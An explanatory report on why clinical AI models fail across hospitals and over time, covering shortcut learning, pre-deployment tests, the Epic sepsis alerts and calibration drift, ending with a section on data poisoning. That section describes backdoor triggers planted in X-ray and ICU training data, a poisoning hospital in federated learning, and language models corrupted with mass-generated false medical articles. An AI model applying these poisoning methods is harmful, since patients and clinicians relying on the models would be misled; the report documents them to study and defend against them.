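Newer models are not always more robust. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74 on the robustness index, below its predecessor Phikon at 0.84, although Virchow2 and UNI2-h both improved on earlier versions. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) reports that the index correlates with another measure, based on how tightly images from the same centre cluster.

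The problem persisted in 2026 but was at least partly treatable. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) gave ten models extra training to make them less sensitive to staining and scanners. The models' average score on a later version of the robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Scores for single datasets on this version ranged from 0.01 to 0.97. Before the extra training, Phikon-v2's representations of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch centres grouped by centre and not at all by whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards they grouped by cancer and hardly at all by centre, even though the extra training had used no images from those centres.

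The three Dutch centres that shared a type of scanner had originally formed a single group. The features that seem to identify a hospital may therefore come largely from its scanner, so replacing the scanner could disrupt a model even if the model is still used at the same hospital.

### Whether complexity is to blame

Simple models can fail this way too. The ranking that scored 0.861 on the pooled data from Mount Sinai and the NIH used only the hospital as input. The model that predicted hip fracture from the circumstances of the X-ray was a logistic regression on ten numbers.

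Simple models of health records also rely on hospital habits, as Duke's model partly did when it used the absence of a test as information. Agniel and colleagues, whom Badgeley and colleagues cite, studied laboratory tests associated with patients' deaths. For 68% of these tests, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did. Timing is informative because a doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is probably worried. But it depends on local routine, and would be misleading at a hospital where nurses draw everyone's blood at that hour.

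DeGrave and colleagues tested the role of complexity by replacing their main network with an older, simpler one and with a logistic regression on features from a network trained on everyday photographs. Neither lost less performance on outside data than the main network. Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that changing the data had a sizeable effect while changing the architecture had little. The test is limited because even the logistic regression used features computed by a complex network. DeGrave and colleagues also mention earlier research in which more complex models relied more on false clues, but that research gave some training examples extra weight, which theirs did not.

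Greater capacity lets a model identify the hospital from raw data, even where nobody recorded it. In a logistic regression on health records, the clue is usually a column, such as the time of an order, and an analyst can read its weight or delete it. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues used has almost seven million parameters, and the hospital can be identified from most regions of an image, so there is no column to delete. A complex model can also combine many faint clues that a simple model couldn't use individually.

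The capacity that lets a model learn features of the hospital also lets it learn the disease. The stronger hip-fracture model passed the matching test, while the weaker one failed. The stronger model also had more and better-labelled data, so the comparison doesn't prove that capacity helped, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that simpler models are safer. Replacing a network with a simple model does more to make the model easy to inspect than to keep it from learning hospital-specific features.

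### Tests before deployment

A hospital or developer can run six tests, roughly in order of cost. None of them is sufficient alone.

The easiest test is to predict the site from the model's representations. The tester runs images from several hospitals through the model, saves the representations and trains a small classifier to identify the hospital. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the model probably has little information about the site, though a more flexible classifier might still find some. In practice, the small classifier nearly always does better than guessing. Among the models that de Jong and colleagues tested, even one with unusually poor recognition of the centre was right for 69% of images, with five centres to choose from. The test is worth repeating for the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order.

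A positive result on the site test does not show that the model uses information about the hospital. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) studied two chest X-ray networks that represent each image as 1,024 numbers. A final linear step turns these numbers into scores for five diagnoses. Since the five scores can depend on at most five independent combinations of the numbers, the representation can change in 1,019 other independent directions without affecting the scores. The team made such changes and confirmed that the predictions stayed the same. Information about the hospital could lie entirely in those directions, so the site test is more useful for deciding what to investigate next than for rejecting a model.

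Scoring the model separately at each site requires no new data if there is a record of where each image came from. This would have exposed the pneumonia network's weakness, since it scored 0.931 on pooled images but 0.805 and 0.733 at the individual sites. Pooled scores can mislead even when a model was trained at only one hospital. The network that Zech and colleagues trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH, but 0.862 on the two combined. It may simply have rated Mount Sinai's images as more likely to show pneumonia because the patients there were sicker.

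Within-site scores don't reveal whether a model relies on clues that vary inside a hospital, such as the scanner used on the wards. To check for these, a tester can compare patients from the same department who were imaged on the same scanner, or match patients as Badgeley and colleagues did. Matching accounts only for variables that were recorded and that the tester included. If the team had matched only on age and sex, the hip-fracture model would have kept an AUROC of 0.76 and looked sound. Matching can also remove medically legitimate clues, such as a recent fall, so a drop in the score doesn't prove that the model relied on features of the hospital. Each subdivision also leaves fewer patients with the disease, which makes the scores less certain.

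The third test is to leave one hospital out. With five hospitals, the developer trains five models, each on four hospitals, and tests each model on the one left out. A model that relied on recognising its training hospitals should do worse at the excluded hospital. The spread of the five scores also gives some idea of how much performance will vary at a new site. Zech and colleagues ran a similar test, training on two systems and testing on Indiana, but they did not rotate the hospital they left out.

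Leaving hospitals out tests the training method rather than the deployed model, which the developer normally trains afterwards on data from all five hospitals. The test also misses misleading clues that all the hospitals share. If every hospital uses portable machines for its sickest patients, a model can treat the look of a portable X-ray as evidence of pneumonia and still pass the test each time.

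External validation tests the finished model. It exposed the faults in the COVID-19 models, and most hospitals would regard it as the main safeguard, but a model can still pass if it relies on clues that are also present at the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022) explain in *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* why the beam direction matters. Staff usually image severely ill COVID-19 patients lying down, with the beam passing from front to back, and healthier ones standing, with the beam passing from back to front. A model can therefore predict severity from the beam direction at almost any hospital. It would be accurate on average but of little use to a doctor who already knows that the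 patient is too ill to stand.

Models can also learn to rely on signs of treatment. Zech and colleagues describe how a model for pneumothorax, air trapped outside the lung, might learn to detect the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Such a model could pass external validation everywhere and still miss the patients who need the diagnosis, those in the emergency department who haven't been treated yet.

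External scores also depend on how the outside hospital labels its images. In *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology*, the AUROC was 5% to 11% higher on outside images than on images from the original study. The outside set contained more images on which human readers agreed, so the task was easier. If a model relied partly on hospital-specific features, it could lose performance on outside images, but clearer labels could offset that loss and make the model appear to generalize well.

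Altering a suspect feature, such as a hospital's marker, comes closest to proving that the model uses it. The tester covers the marker, moves it or swaps it with one from another hospital, and measures how much the prediction changes. Any edit can change a network's prediction, so the tester also needs a comparison edit, such as the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues used. Their swap showed an effect on particular images, but estimating how much the model's overall performance depends on the marker would require repeating the edit across a whole test set and recalculating the AUROC.

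The weakness is that somebody must first suspect the feature. DeGrave and colleagues reduced this problem with a second kind of network that redraws a negative image to look positive, and the reverse. It darkened or lightened the lungs, as real disease would, but it also added and removed markers and changed the image borders. Another approach is to test the data before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each look for one suspect property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative images, a diagnostic model could use the same property. The public COVIDx dataset had both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts, while three datasets curated by medical professionals had neither, though they may contain shortcuts that were not tested for.

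Covering a marker also removes only one clue to the hospital. The NIH could be identified from 36 of 49 image regions, so blacking out the corners of every image probably leaves the hospital recognisable.

The last test is a silent run, like Duke's, on local patients. It is the only one of the six that combines the hospital's own patients, scanners and data feed. However, it needs outcome labels, and a short run may yield few, as Duke's did. It also doesn't show how doctors will respond to the predictions.

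A silent run can also miss a model's reliance on hospital-specific features. A model that learned patterns tied to the hospital's current practices and equipment will do well while those patterns hold, but may fail when the hospital replaces a scanner or moves sicker patients to a different ward. Breaking the results down by scanner and department helps detect this reliance, if there are enough patients.

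### Balancing the sites, or hiding them from the model

Site balancing makes the disease equally common at every hospital in the training data, so the hospital no longer predicts the label. It worked in the experiment with five training sets, where the model trained on the balanced set had almost the same AUROC at the two hospitals its training data came from (0.739) as at Indiana (0.732).

Balancing hospitals can require discarding much of the training data. To balance hospitals A and B at a pneumonia rate of 2%, a developer would have to discard 286 of A's 300 pneumonias. Balancing them at 30% would mean keeping only about 67 of B's 1,000 images. Giving B's pneumonias more weight avoids discarding anything, but then 20 patients largely determine what the model learns about B. The loss of data can outweigh the benefit of balancing. The pneumonia network trained on all the unbalanced images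 scored 0.815 at Indiana, while the one trained on a much smaller balanced set scored 0.732. With 39 pneumonias at Indiana, the gap could be partly chance, but the result is no evidence that balancing justifies a large loss of data.

A balanced model also returns probabilities based on the artificial disease rate, so each hospital has to adjust them to its own rate using the odds formula from the worked example. This helps in one way, because the disease rate is useful information and staff can check it when they enter it explicitly.

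Balancing equalises only the factors the developer chose. Clues such as the ward scanner remain, as do any differences in disease severity between hospitals.

Site-invariant training keeps all the images and tries to remove the site from the representation. In the usual adversarial version, a second network tries to identify the site from the representation, and the main network's loss rises when it succeeds:

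total loss = (disease loss) − λ × (site loss)

The site loss is the second network's error, and λ sets how much weight training gives to removing information about the site. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs (2020)* uses the same idea to remove information about the direction of the X-ray beam. The resulting pneumonia model performed better at outside hospitals than an ordinary model or models built with earlier methods for handling such clues.

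Removing all information about the site forces the model to make errors when disease rates differ between hospitals. If the representations from hospitals A and B are indistinguishable, the model must flag the same share of patients at both. Suppose it flags 160 in every 1,000, which is the overall pneumonia rate. It can then find at most 160 of the 300 pneumonias at A, and at least 140 of its 160 alerts at B are false. A developer can avoid this by requiring the representations to match only among patients with the same label, or by first balancing disease rates across the sites.

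Neither remedy works when every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, as in the first COVID-19 dataset. The source then matches the label exactly, so removing information about the source also removes information about the label. DeGrave and colleagues say this rules out the popular methods that rely on making a model invariant to the data source.

The extra training that Filiot and colleagues gave to pathology models seems to sacrifice less performance. They report no trade-off between robustness and performance, and average scores improved on all three of their performance benchmarks. Some individual scores fell, though. H0-mini got worse overall on a benchmark of tissue classification and related tasks, and GenBio-PathFM became slightly worse at predicting gene activity. The team works for Waiv, which developed the method, so independent replication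 would make the result more convincing. The benchmarks cover many general tasks, so a hospital would still need to test the classifier it plans to use.

Better data collection addresses the cause. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases, and that clinicians help identify likely clues before training begins. This takes longer than combining public datasets and does not guarantee equal disease rates. But it provides enough positive and negative cases at each hospital to score the model within hospitals, balance the data without discarding most of it, and notice when a model has learned features of the scanner.

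## What changes after deployment, and the failures on record

A model that passed every test before launch can still fail later, because the hospital around it keeps changing. In their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) sort the causes into three groups: technology, population and setting, and behaviour. They turn these into questions a hospital can ask about its own site. The table adapts the questions and adds, for each change, the kind of shift it usually causes and a record that would show it.

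| Change | Usual kind of shift | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | | |
| New scanner, or new software on an old one | Covariate shift | Scanner service log |
| New laboratory assay | Covariate shift, often with concept drift | Laboratory change notice |
| New diagnosis codes | Covariate shift and concept drift | Coding update |
| New or updated record software | Covariate shift | IT change log, list of field mappings |
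| **Population and setting** | | |
| Merger, new clinic or new patient group | Covariate shift | Admission mix by age, district and referral source |
| Flu season | Label shift | Monthly counts of diagnoses |
| New disease | Concept drift, usually with the other kinds | Infection-control reports |
| New treatment | Concept drift | Pharmacy records, treatment guidelines |
| **Behaviour** | | |
| New payment rules | Concept drift if codes serve as outcome labels | Billing notices |
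| New standard set of test orders | Covariate shift and concept drift | Log of changes to order sets |
| Publicity brings in patients with fewer symptoms | Covariate shift and label shift | Referral counts, share of tests that are positive |
| New definition of the disease | Concept drift | Minutes of the clinical committee |
| Staff act on the model's own alerts | Concept drift | Alert and treatment logs |

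The middle column is approximate, especially for changes in measurement. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift*, class these changes as covariate shift. But if the same recorded value now describes a different kind of patient, p(y | x) has changed as well. For example, damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood. Older tests detected it almost only after a heart attack, while newer, more sensitive ones can detect it in many other conditions. A model that had learned to treat detectable troponin as a heart attack would raise more false alarms after the switch, even with the same patients.

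### Documented examples of each cause

Some technical changes are so small that nobody thinks to tell the people responsible for the model. Rotalinti and colleagues, reporting for a working group of the UK medicines regulator, describe a retrospective evaluation of a breast-screening model. After a software update to the mammography equipment, the share of women the model would have recalled for more tests tripled. Halamka and Cerrato report in *Shift Happens* that an algorithm at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, broke when a vendor's minor software release changed the format of the results.

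Finlayson and colleagues describe further cases in the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*. A model that predicted death in intensive care deteriorated suddenly when the record software changed from CareVue to MetaVision, because the two stored identical measurements differently. Its developers fixed this by changing how they prepared the inputs. In insurance claims from more than 18 million adults, the frequency of one in six diagnostic categories rose or fell by more than 20% when ICD-10 codes replaced ICD-9, a switch that Fernández-Narro and colleagues linked to worse predictions in Boston.

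A vendor can also change the model itself. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions several months apart and gave a different answer 25.5% of the time. Language models can vary their answers without any update, so drift may not explain all of the changed answers.

In the second group, new treatments are a common cause of slow change. Finlayson and colleagues cite an English study in which a cardiovascular risk model became miscalibrated over time, most likely because more people were taking statins, which lower the risk.

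New payment rules can change medical records much faster than a treatment changes patients' health. When the US introduced new codes and payment categories for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, recorded cases of non-severe sepsis doubled almost immediately and severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold. Recorded mortality among these patients fell at the same time, which suggests that hospitals had begun to code milder cases as sepsis. Small clinical habits can also affect a model's accuracy. The specificity of a commercial melanoma detector differed by up to 40% depending on whether someone had marked the skin with a surgical pen.

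### The Michigan sepsis alert

The best-known case of a hospital switching off a model because of dataset shift involves the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the record-software company Epic Systems. Its first version is a logistic regression that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. The University of Michigan's hospital used the model to alert staff to possible sepsis. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses were reporting too many alerts, and the hospital's AI committee turned the alerts off.

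Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee, explain that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Suppose that 20 of 100 feverish patients have bacterial sepsis. If 100 feverish COVID-19 patients join them and only two of the new patients have it, the share falls from 20% to 11%. This change is called concept drift, and it makes a model trained on the earlier patients overestimate how strongly fever indicates bacterial sepsis.

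In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, counting at most one per patient per day.

| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
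| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

About half of the rise in the last column comes from a drop in the number of patients, not from fever. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed the patients least likely to trigger an alert. If alerts had stayed at 953 while the number of patients fell to 6,634, the share would still have risen from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise comes from about 400 additional alerts a day.

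The study did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether those additional alerts were wrong. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many alerts may have been for patients who were deteriorating. The letter calls the Michigan alerts spurious but gives no count of false ones. Halamka and Cerrato go further and say that COVID-19 made the tool ineffective, which nobody has shown. Pausing the tool was still reasonable, because nurses had little time to spare and hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment for a virus.

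The pause was temporary. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that all their study sites, including Michigan, used the first version for live alerts until a second version replaced it.

### The same model before the pandemic

The Epic model had a different problem at Michigan that COVID-19 cannot explain. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalizations there, 7% of them with sepsis. They found an AUROC of 0.63, which they describe as substantially worse than the developer had reported. Sensitivity was 33% and positive predictive value 12%, according to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. These figures imply that the model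 flagged nearly one hospitalization in five but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but also lower the already poor sensitivity, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. A disagreement about the outcome label explains more than the threshold does. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which a member of the research team called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

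The Epic sepsis model's poor performance at Michigan looks more like a failure to transfer between hospitals than a decline over time, because there is no evidence that the model had ever worked well there. The two are hard to separate completely, since some drift could have occurred between development and testing. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the developer used records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and the Michigan test covered 2018 and 2019.

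*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the first version's AUROC in external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is good.

Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses decision trees trained on each hospital's own records, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) notes that its outcome label follows clinical criteria for sepsis. The 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, with the first version running silently for comparison. The second version had a higher AUROC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

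Most of its alerts were still false. With the threshold set to find 60% of sepsis cases, positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. The score needed to reach that sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, since the model's early scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Each site contributed data from a single period that began when the new version went live, so the results do not show whether the model's performance will last over the years.

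Other models have lost accuracy when used at a new site. Finlayson and colleagues cite a predictor of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes whose AUROC was 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data and 0.74 at a public hospital. Halamka and Cerrato describe a vendor's stroke detector that found one of ten known strokes on Mayo Clinic CT scans. The vendor had not trained the detector on scans like Mayo's, which use a quarter of the usual radiation dose and so have a different amount of noise. Testing ten old scans was enough to expose that fault. Decline over time is harder to catch because someone has to keep measuring the model's accuracy.

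### Measured decline over years

Long follow-up studies usually find that a model continues to rank patients about as well as before, while its probabilities become less accurate. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared seven modelling methods, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, using admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals. Davis trained models on admissions from 2003 to predict kidney injury acquired in hospital, then tested them on admissions through 2012. AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but all seven models increasingly overestimated the risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions over those years. A model whose average prediction stayed at 7.7% would by then have overestimated the risk by about a quarter.

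Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018), in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, did the same for death within 30 days, starting from admissions in 2006. Calibration also worsened in that study. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than most of the regressions in these studies, so the complexity that helps a model pick up features of the hospital seems to have limited drift here. One form of logistic regression, which penalizes large coefficients, matched the random forest for mortality.

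The error can become large, as it did for EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* summarizes the model's record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

| | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Predicted ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the period (2001) | 5.6% | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| End of the period (2011) | 7.6% | 2.8% | 2.7 |

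EuroSCORE's average predicted risk of death rose while deaths fell. The patients must therefore have looked riskier on EuroSCORE's inputs (covariate shift), yet died less often than similar patients had a decade earlier (concept drift). Better surgery and aftercare are a likely reason. A surgeon who relied on the 2011 predictions might have refused to operate on patients who would probably have survived.

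Models decline at different speeds. Guan and colleagues summarize a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland in which four models predicting in-hospital death stayed useful for more than a year and then gradually got worse. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in its original period. The loss is modest for nearly a decade without an update, but a busy ward would notice the extra false alarms.

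The veterans' risk score is a more recent case of a model losing accuracy as the outcome it predicted became rarer. Kolla and colleagues found that the score's positive predictive value had fallen.

### Change without harm at two German hospitals

The pandemic did not disrupt every sepsis model. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained separate models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on records up to 2017 or 2018, then tested them on each later year through 2021. The data came from a community hospital and a heart and diabetes centre, with more than 180,000 cases from each.

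No model's AUROC differed significantly between years. The calibration of the sepsis and delirium models did shift, so the team checked whether this would have led to worse decisions. They used net benefit, which counts correct alerts and subtracts false ones at a discount:

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

Here N is the number of predictions and t is the risk at which a doctor would act. If a doctor acts at a 10% risk, then t / (1 − t) is one-ninth, so nine false alerts cancel out one correct alert. Net benefit did not change significantly between years at the thresholds that mattered, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic. By the definitions used here, dataset shift had occurred without harmful shift, at least on these measures.

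These results are only partly reassuring because the study replayed old records instead of following live models, and some of its authors work for Dedalus HealthCare, a health-software company. Only about 2% of patients had sepsis, so the tests could have missed a small decline in performance. Before training, clinicians removed inputs that gave away the answer through hospital routine, such as unrelated laboratory tests that staff order only for high-risk patients. This may have helped keep performance stable, because the models relied less on local habits that the pandemic could disrupt.

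### How often deployed models degrade

Nobody knows what share of deployed models get worse. Estimating it would require a representative list of models in use and repeated measurements of each. Many hospitals have not measured their models' performance even once. Wong and colleagues note in their 2026 validation that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without testing them locally. Guan and colleagues cite a review of 100 commercial radiology products in which 64 had no peer-reviewed evidence.

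The published cases come disproportionately from hospitals with researchers who study their own software. Karandeep Singh, for example, co-wrote the letter on dataset shift, the count of alerts in 24 hospitals and both validations of the Epic model. Sudden failures are also easier to notice than slow ones. Nurses complain when alerts double, but they may not notice when a model gradually stops flagging sick patients.

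Dramatic failures are more likely to be written up than uneventful years, which makes degradation look more common than it is. But failures at hospitals that don't measure their models' performance never reach a journal, which makes it look less common. Long follow-up studies are less prone to this selection because researchers choose the model and the years before they know the result. However, these studies draw on a few large databases and usually test a frozen model, whereas a careful hospital might have updated it.

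Many sites that use Epic's sepsis model have no published results. Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model and more than 100 organizations were still using the first. The 2026 validation covered four health systems.

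## How poisoned data enters clinical AI, and what attacks have achieved

The Epic sepsis alerts and EuroSCORE's predictions went wrong without any tampering. Poisoning requires someone with write access to the data a model will learn from, and many people in health care have that access.

### Who can write to the data

The largest group is staff, including radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who document care, data analysts and research coordinators. Abtahi lists all of these, and none of them needs access to the model or its code. A technician handles one patient's images at a time, whereas an analyst who prepares the training data could change thousands of labels at once. What patients tell a doctor also ends up in the record. In one of Abtahi's hypothetical scenarios, someone pays 200 to 500 people to pose as patients with scripted histories, which transcription software enters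 as fact. Abtahi gives this scenario a low confidence rating and says it has no precedent.

Hospitals store their scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS). If a hospital retrains a model on its own archive, anyone who can alter the archive can influence the model. If the vendor supplies a finished model and never retrains it on local scans, a falsified scan could still mislead a doctor, but the model would not learn from it.

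A partner hospital can also poison a shared model. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends back only the changed parameters, which a central server averages. The other hospitals cannot inspect the records behind an update. A dishonest participant can train on false records or edit the update directly.

A hospital that builds on a vendor's pretrained model inherits whatever the model learned from the vendor's data. Das and colleagues describe PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers altered an open language model to spread misinformation when its input contained certain words, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, planted false biomedical facts in a model by changing 1.1% of its weights.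 Both teams edited a finished model rather than its training data, so neither attack was data poisoning, but a hospital that downloaded such a model would face much the same problem.

Finally, language models are trained on text from the open web, where anyone can publish. The Pile, a popular training dataset, has 22 parts. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* classes seven of them as open to tampering, including a general web crawl, GitHub and YouTube subtitles. Most mentions of medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed, the US government's index and archive of biomedical papers, but a significant share come from the web crawl.

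The scientific literature is safer than the web, but it can still be poisoned. In 2024 Yang and colleagues showed how a fake paper could poison a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of statements such as "this drug treats that disease" that software extracts from published papers. The attack targeted the database and the people who consult it, but language models learn from the same papers.

### Why a few consistent records are enough

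Take the simplest model that could learn a backdoor, a logistic regression with an extra input t that equals 1 if an image contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes the weight on t in proportion to

Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) tᵢ

where yᵢ is the label of record i and pᵢ is the model's current prediction for it. Every clean record has t = 0 and drops out of the sum, however many clean records there are. Only the poisoned records move the weight. Since they all carry the same label, they all move it the same way, until the model returns that label whenever the trigger appears. Wrong labels scattered at random share no pattern, so their effects partly cancel.

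Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger either, so the weight on t never affects them and accuracy on them holds. A neural network has no separate input for the trigger and must learn to detect it from pixels, using parameters that clean images also influence. Its response to the trigger is therefore less completely separated from its handling of clean images. Otherwise, it learns to use the trigger in the same way that the COVID-19 networks learned to rely on left-right markers.

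If the attacker's pattern is a patient group or a topic such as vaccines, truthful records about it also have t = 1 and push the weight back, so more clean data dilutes the attack.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports backdoor experiments on small images of handwritten digits and clothing. The planted behaviour appeared in 97% to 100% of the images with a trigger, even when the model was simple. Accuracy on clean digits changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. The largest drop in accuracy on clean clothing images was 3.3 points, for a linear classifier with a fifth of its training data poisoned. The random forest had the best clean accuracy and was among the easiest models to backdoor.

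### Attacks on X-rays and patient records

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, attacked a pneumonia classifier to test ways of detecting the attack. The training set was 4,708 X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST, a public collection of images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. Tamang added a small white square to some of the pneumonia images, relabelled them as normal, and trained the network five times at each level of poisoning. Attack success in the table is the share of pneumonia test images that the model classifies as normal when the square is added.

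| Share of training set poisoned | Images altered | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.9% | 86.6% |
| 1% | 47 | 98.9% | 86.9% |
| 5% | 235 | 99.9% | 86.2% |
| 10% | 471 | 100% | 75.6% |

Poisoning just 47 images was enough to make the model miss nearly every pneumonia case marked with the square, and its accuracy on ordinary X-rays did not reveal the problem. Poisoning 10% of the images would have gained the attacker almost nothing more and risked discovery, because accuracy on ordinary X-rays fell by an average of 11 points, though it varied widely between runs.

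This is a single-author preprint on tiny images. The square covered about 1% of each picture and would be obvious to anyone who looked. A real X-ray is thousands of pixels across, and cropping and rescaling it before it reaches the model could blur or remove a small mark. The attacker would also have to get the mark onto the X-ray of the patient whose pneumonia they want the model to miss.

A trigger in a health record can be much less conspicuous. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used a particular arrangement of gaps in the record as the trigger. They attacked four models that predict death in hospital from 17 measurements over a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. Such models often receive a list of which values staff measured and which the software filled in, because gaps are informative, as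 they were for Duke's model. An average of 57% of the cells in these records are already empty, so a few hundred blanks look normal, and the team trained a neural network to place them where gaps usually occur.

The attack succeeded 98% of the time against a linear model, the simplest of the four, with 0.4% of the training records poisoned. An earlier attack that altered the measurements themselves had needed 3%. The area under the precision-recall curve suits rare outcomes better than AUROC does. With 2% of the records poisoned, it fell by up to 0.45 on records with the trigger and by an average of only 0.01 on clean ones.

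The weak point of this attack is using the trigger on a live patient, because the attacker would have to control which measurements appear in the record, hour by hour, for two days. Someone with that much access might find it simpler to falsify the measurements, although a false blood pressure is easier for a nurse to notice than a missing one.

### One dishonest hospital in a federation

The usual way to combine the hospitals' work in federated learning is a weighted average:

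shared parameters = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (parameters from hospital k)

Here nₖ is the number of patients at hospital k and N is the total. Abtahi gives the example of 50 hospitals with 20,000 records each, where one dishonest hospital adds 250 poisoned records. These make up 0.025% of the federation's data but 1.25% of that hospital's, and only that hospital can see the larger share.

Averaging gives that hospital's update a weight of only 2% in each round of training, but its effect can add up over many rounds because the honest hospitals have no images with the trigger that would teach the model to ignore it. If the dishonest hospital leaves early, further training on clean data could weaken the backdoor.

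There is little measured evidence from hospitals. Abtahi's table of experiments lists a success rate of at least 60% for an attack on federated training that used 250 poisoned samples at one malicious participant that held 10,000. The table describes the setting as a simulated federation, gives no accuracy on clean data, and cites a paper on poisoning the instruction tuning of language models. Souly and colleagues say that the same paper attacked T5, a text model, and they mention no federation. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if 50 hospitals trained an X-ray classifier together. The mechanism is sound, but it remains uncertain how many poisoned images an attack would need in practice and how much it would reduce accuracy on clean data.

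### False medical articles in The Pile

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested the open-web route on language models they trained from scratch. They used GPT-3.5 to write 50,000 false medical articles for under $100. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the senior author works, gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia. The team added the articles directly to the training text and did not try to get them into a real web crawl, so the experiment measures the effect of misinformation once it is in the data, but not how much of it a developer's filters would catch.

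The first round covered 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The team trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31 billion tokens each. One model was trained on clean text. For each of the other six, false articles about one of the three fields made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text. Reviewers then read passages the models had written. The poisoned models produced more harmful text on the targeted topics and, according to TechSpot, also on medical topics that the false articles had not covered.

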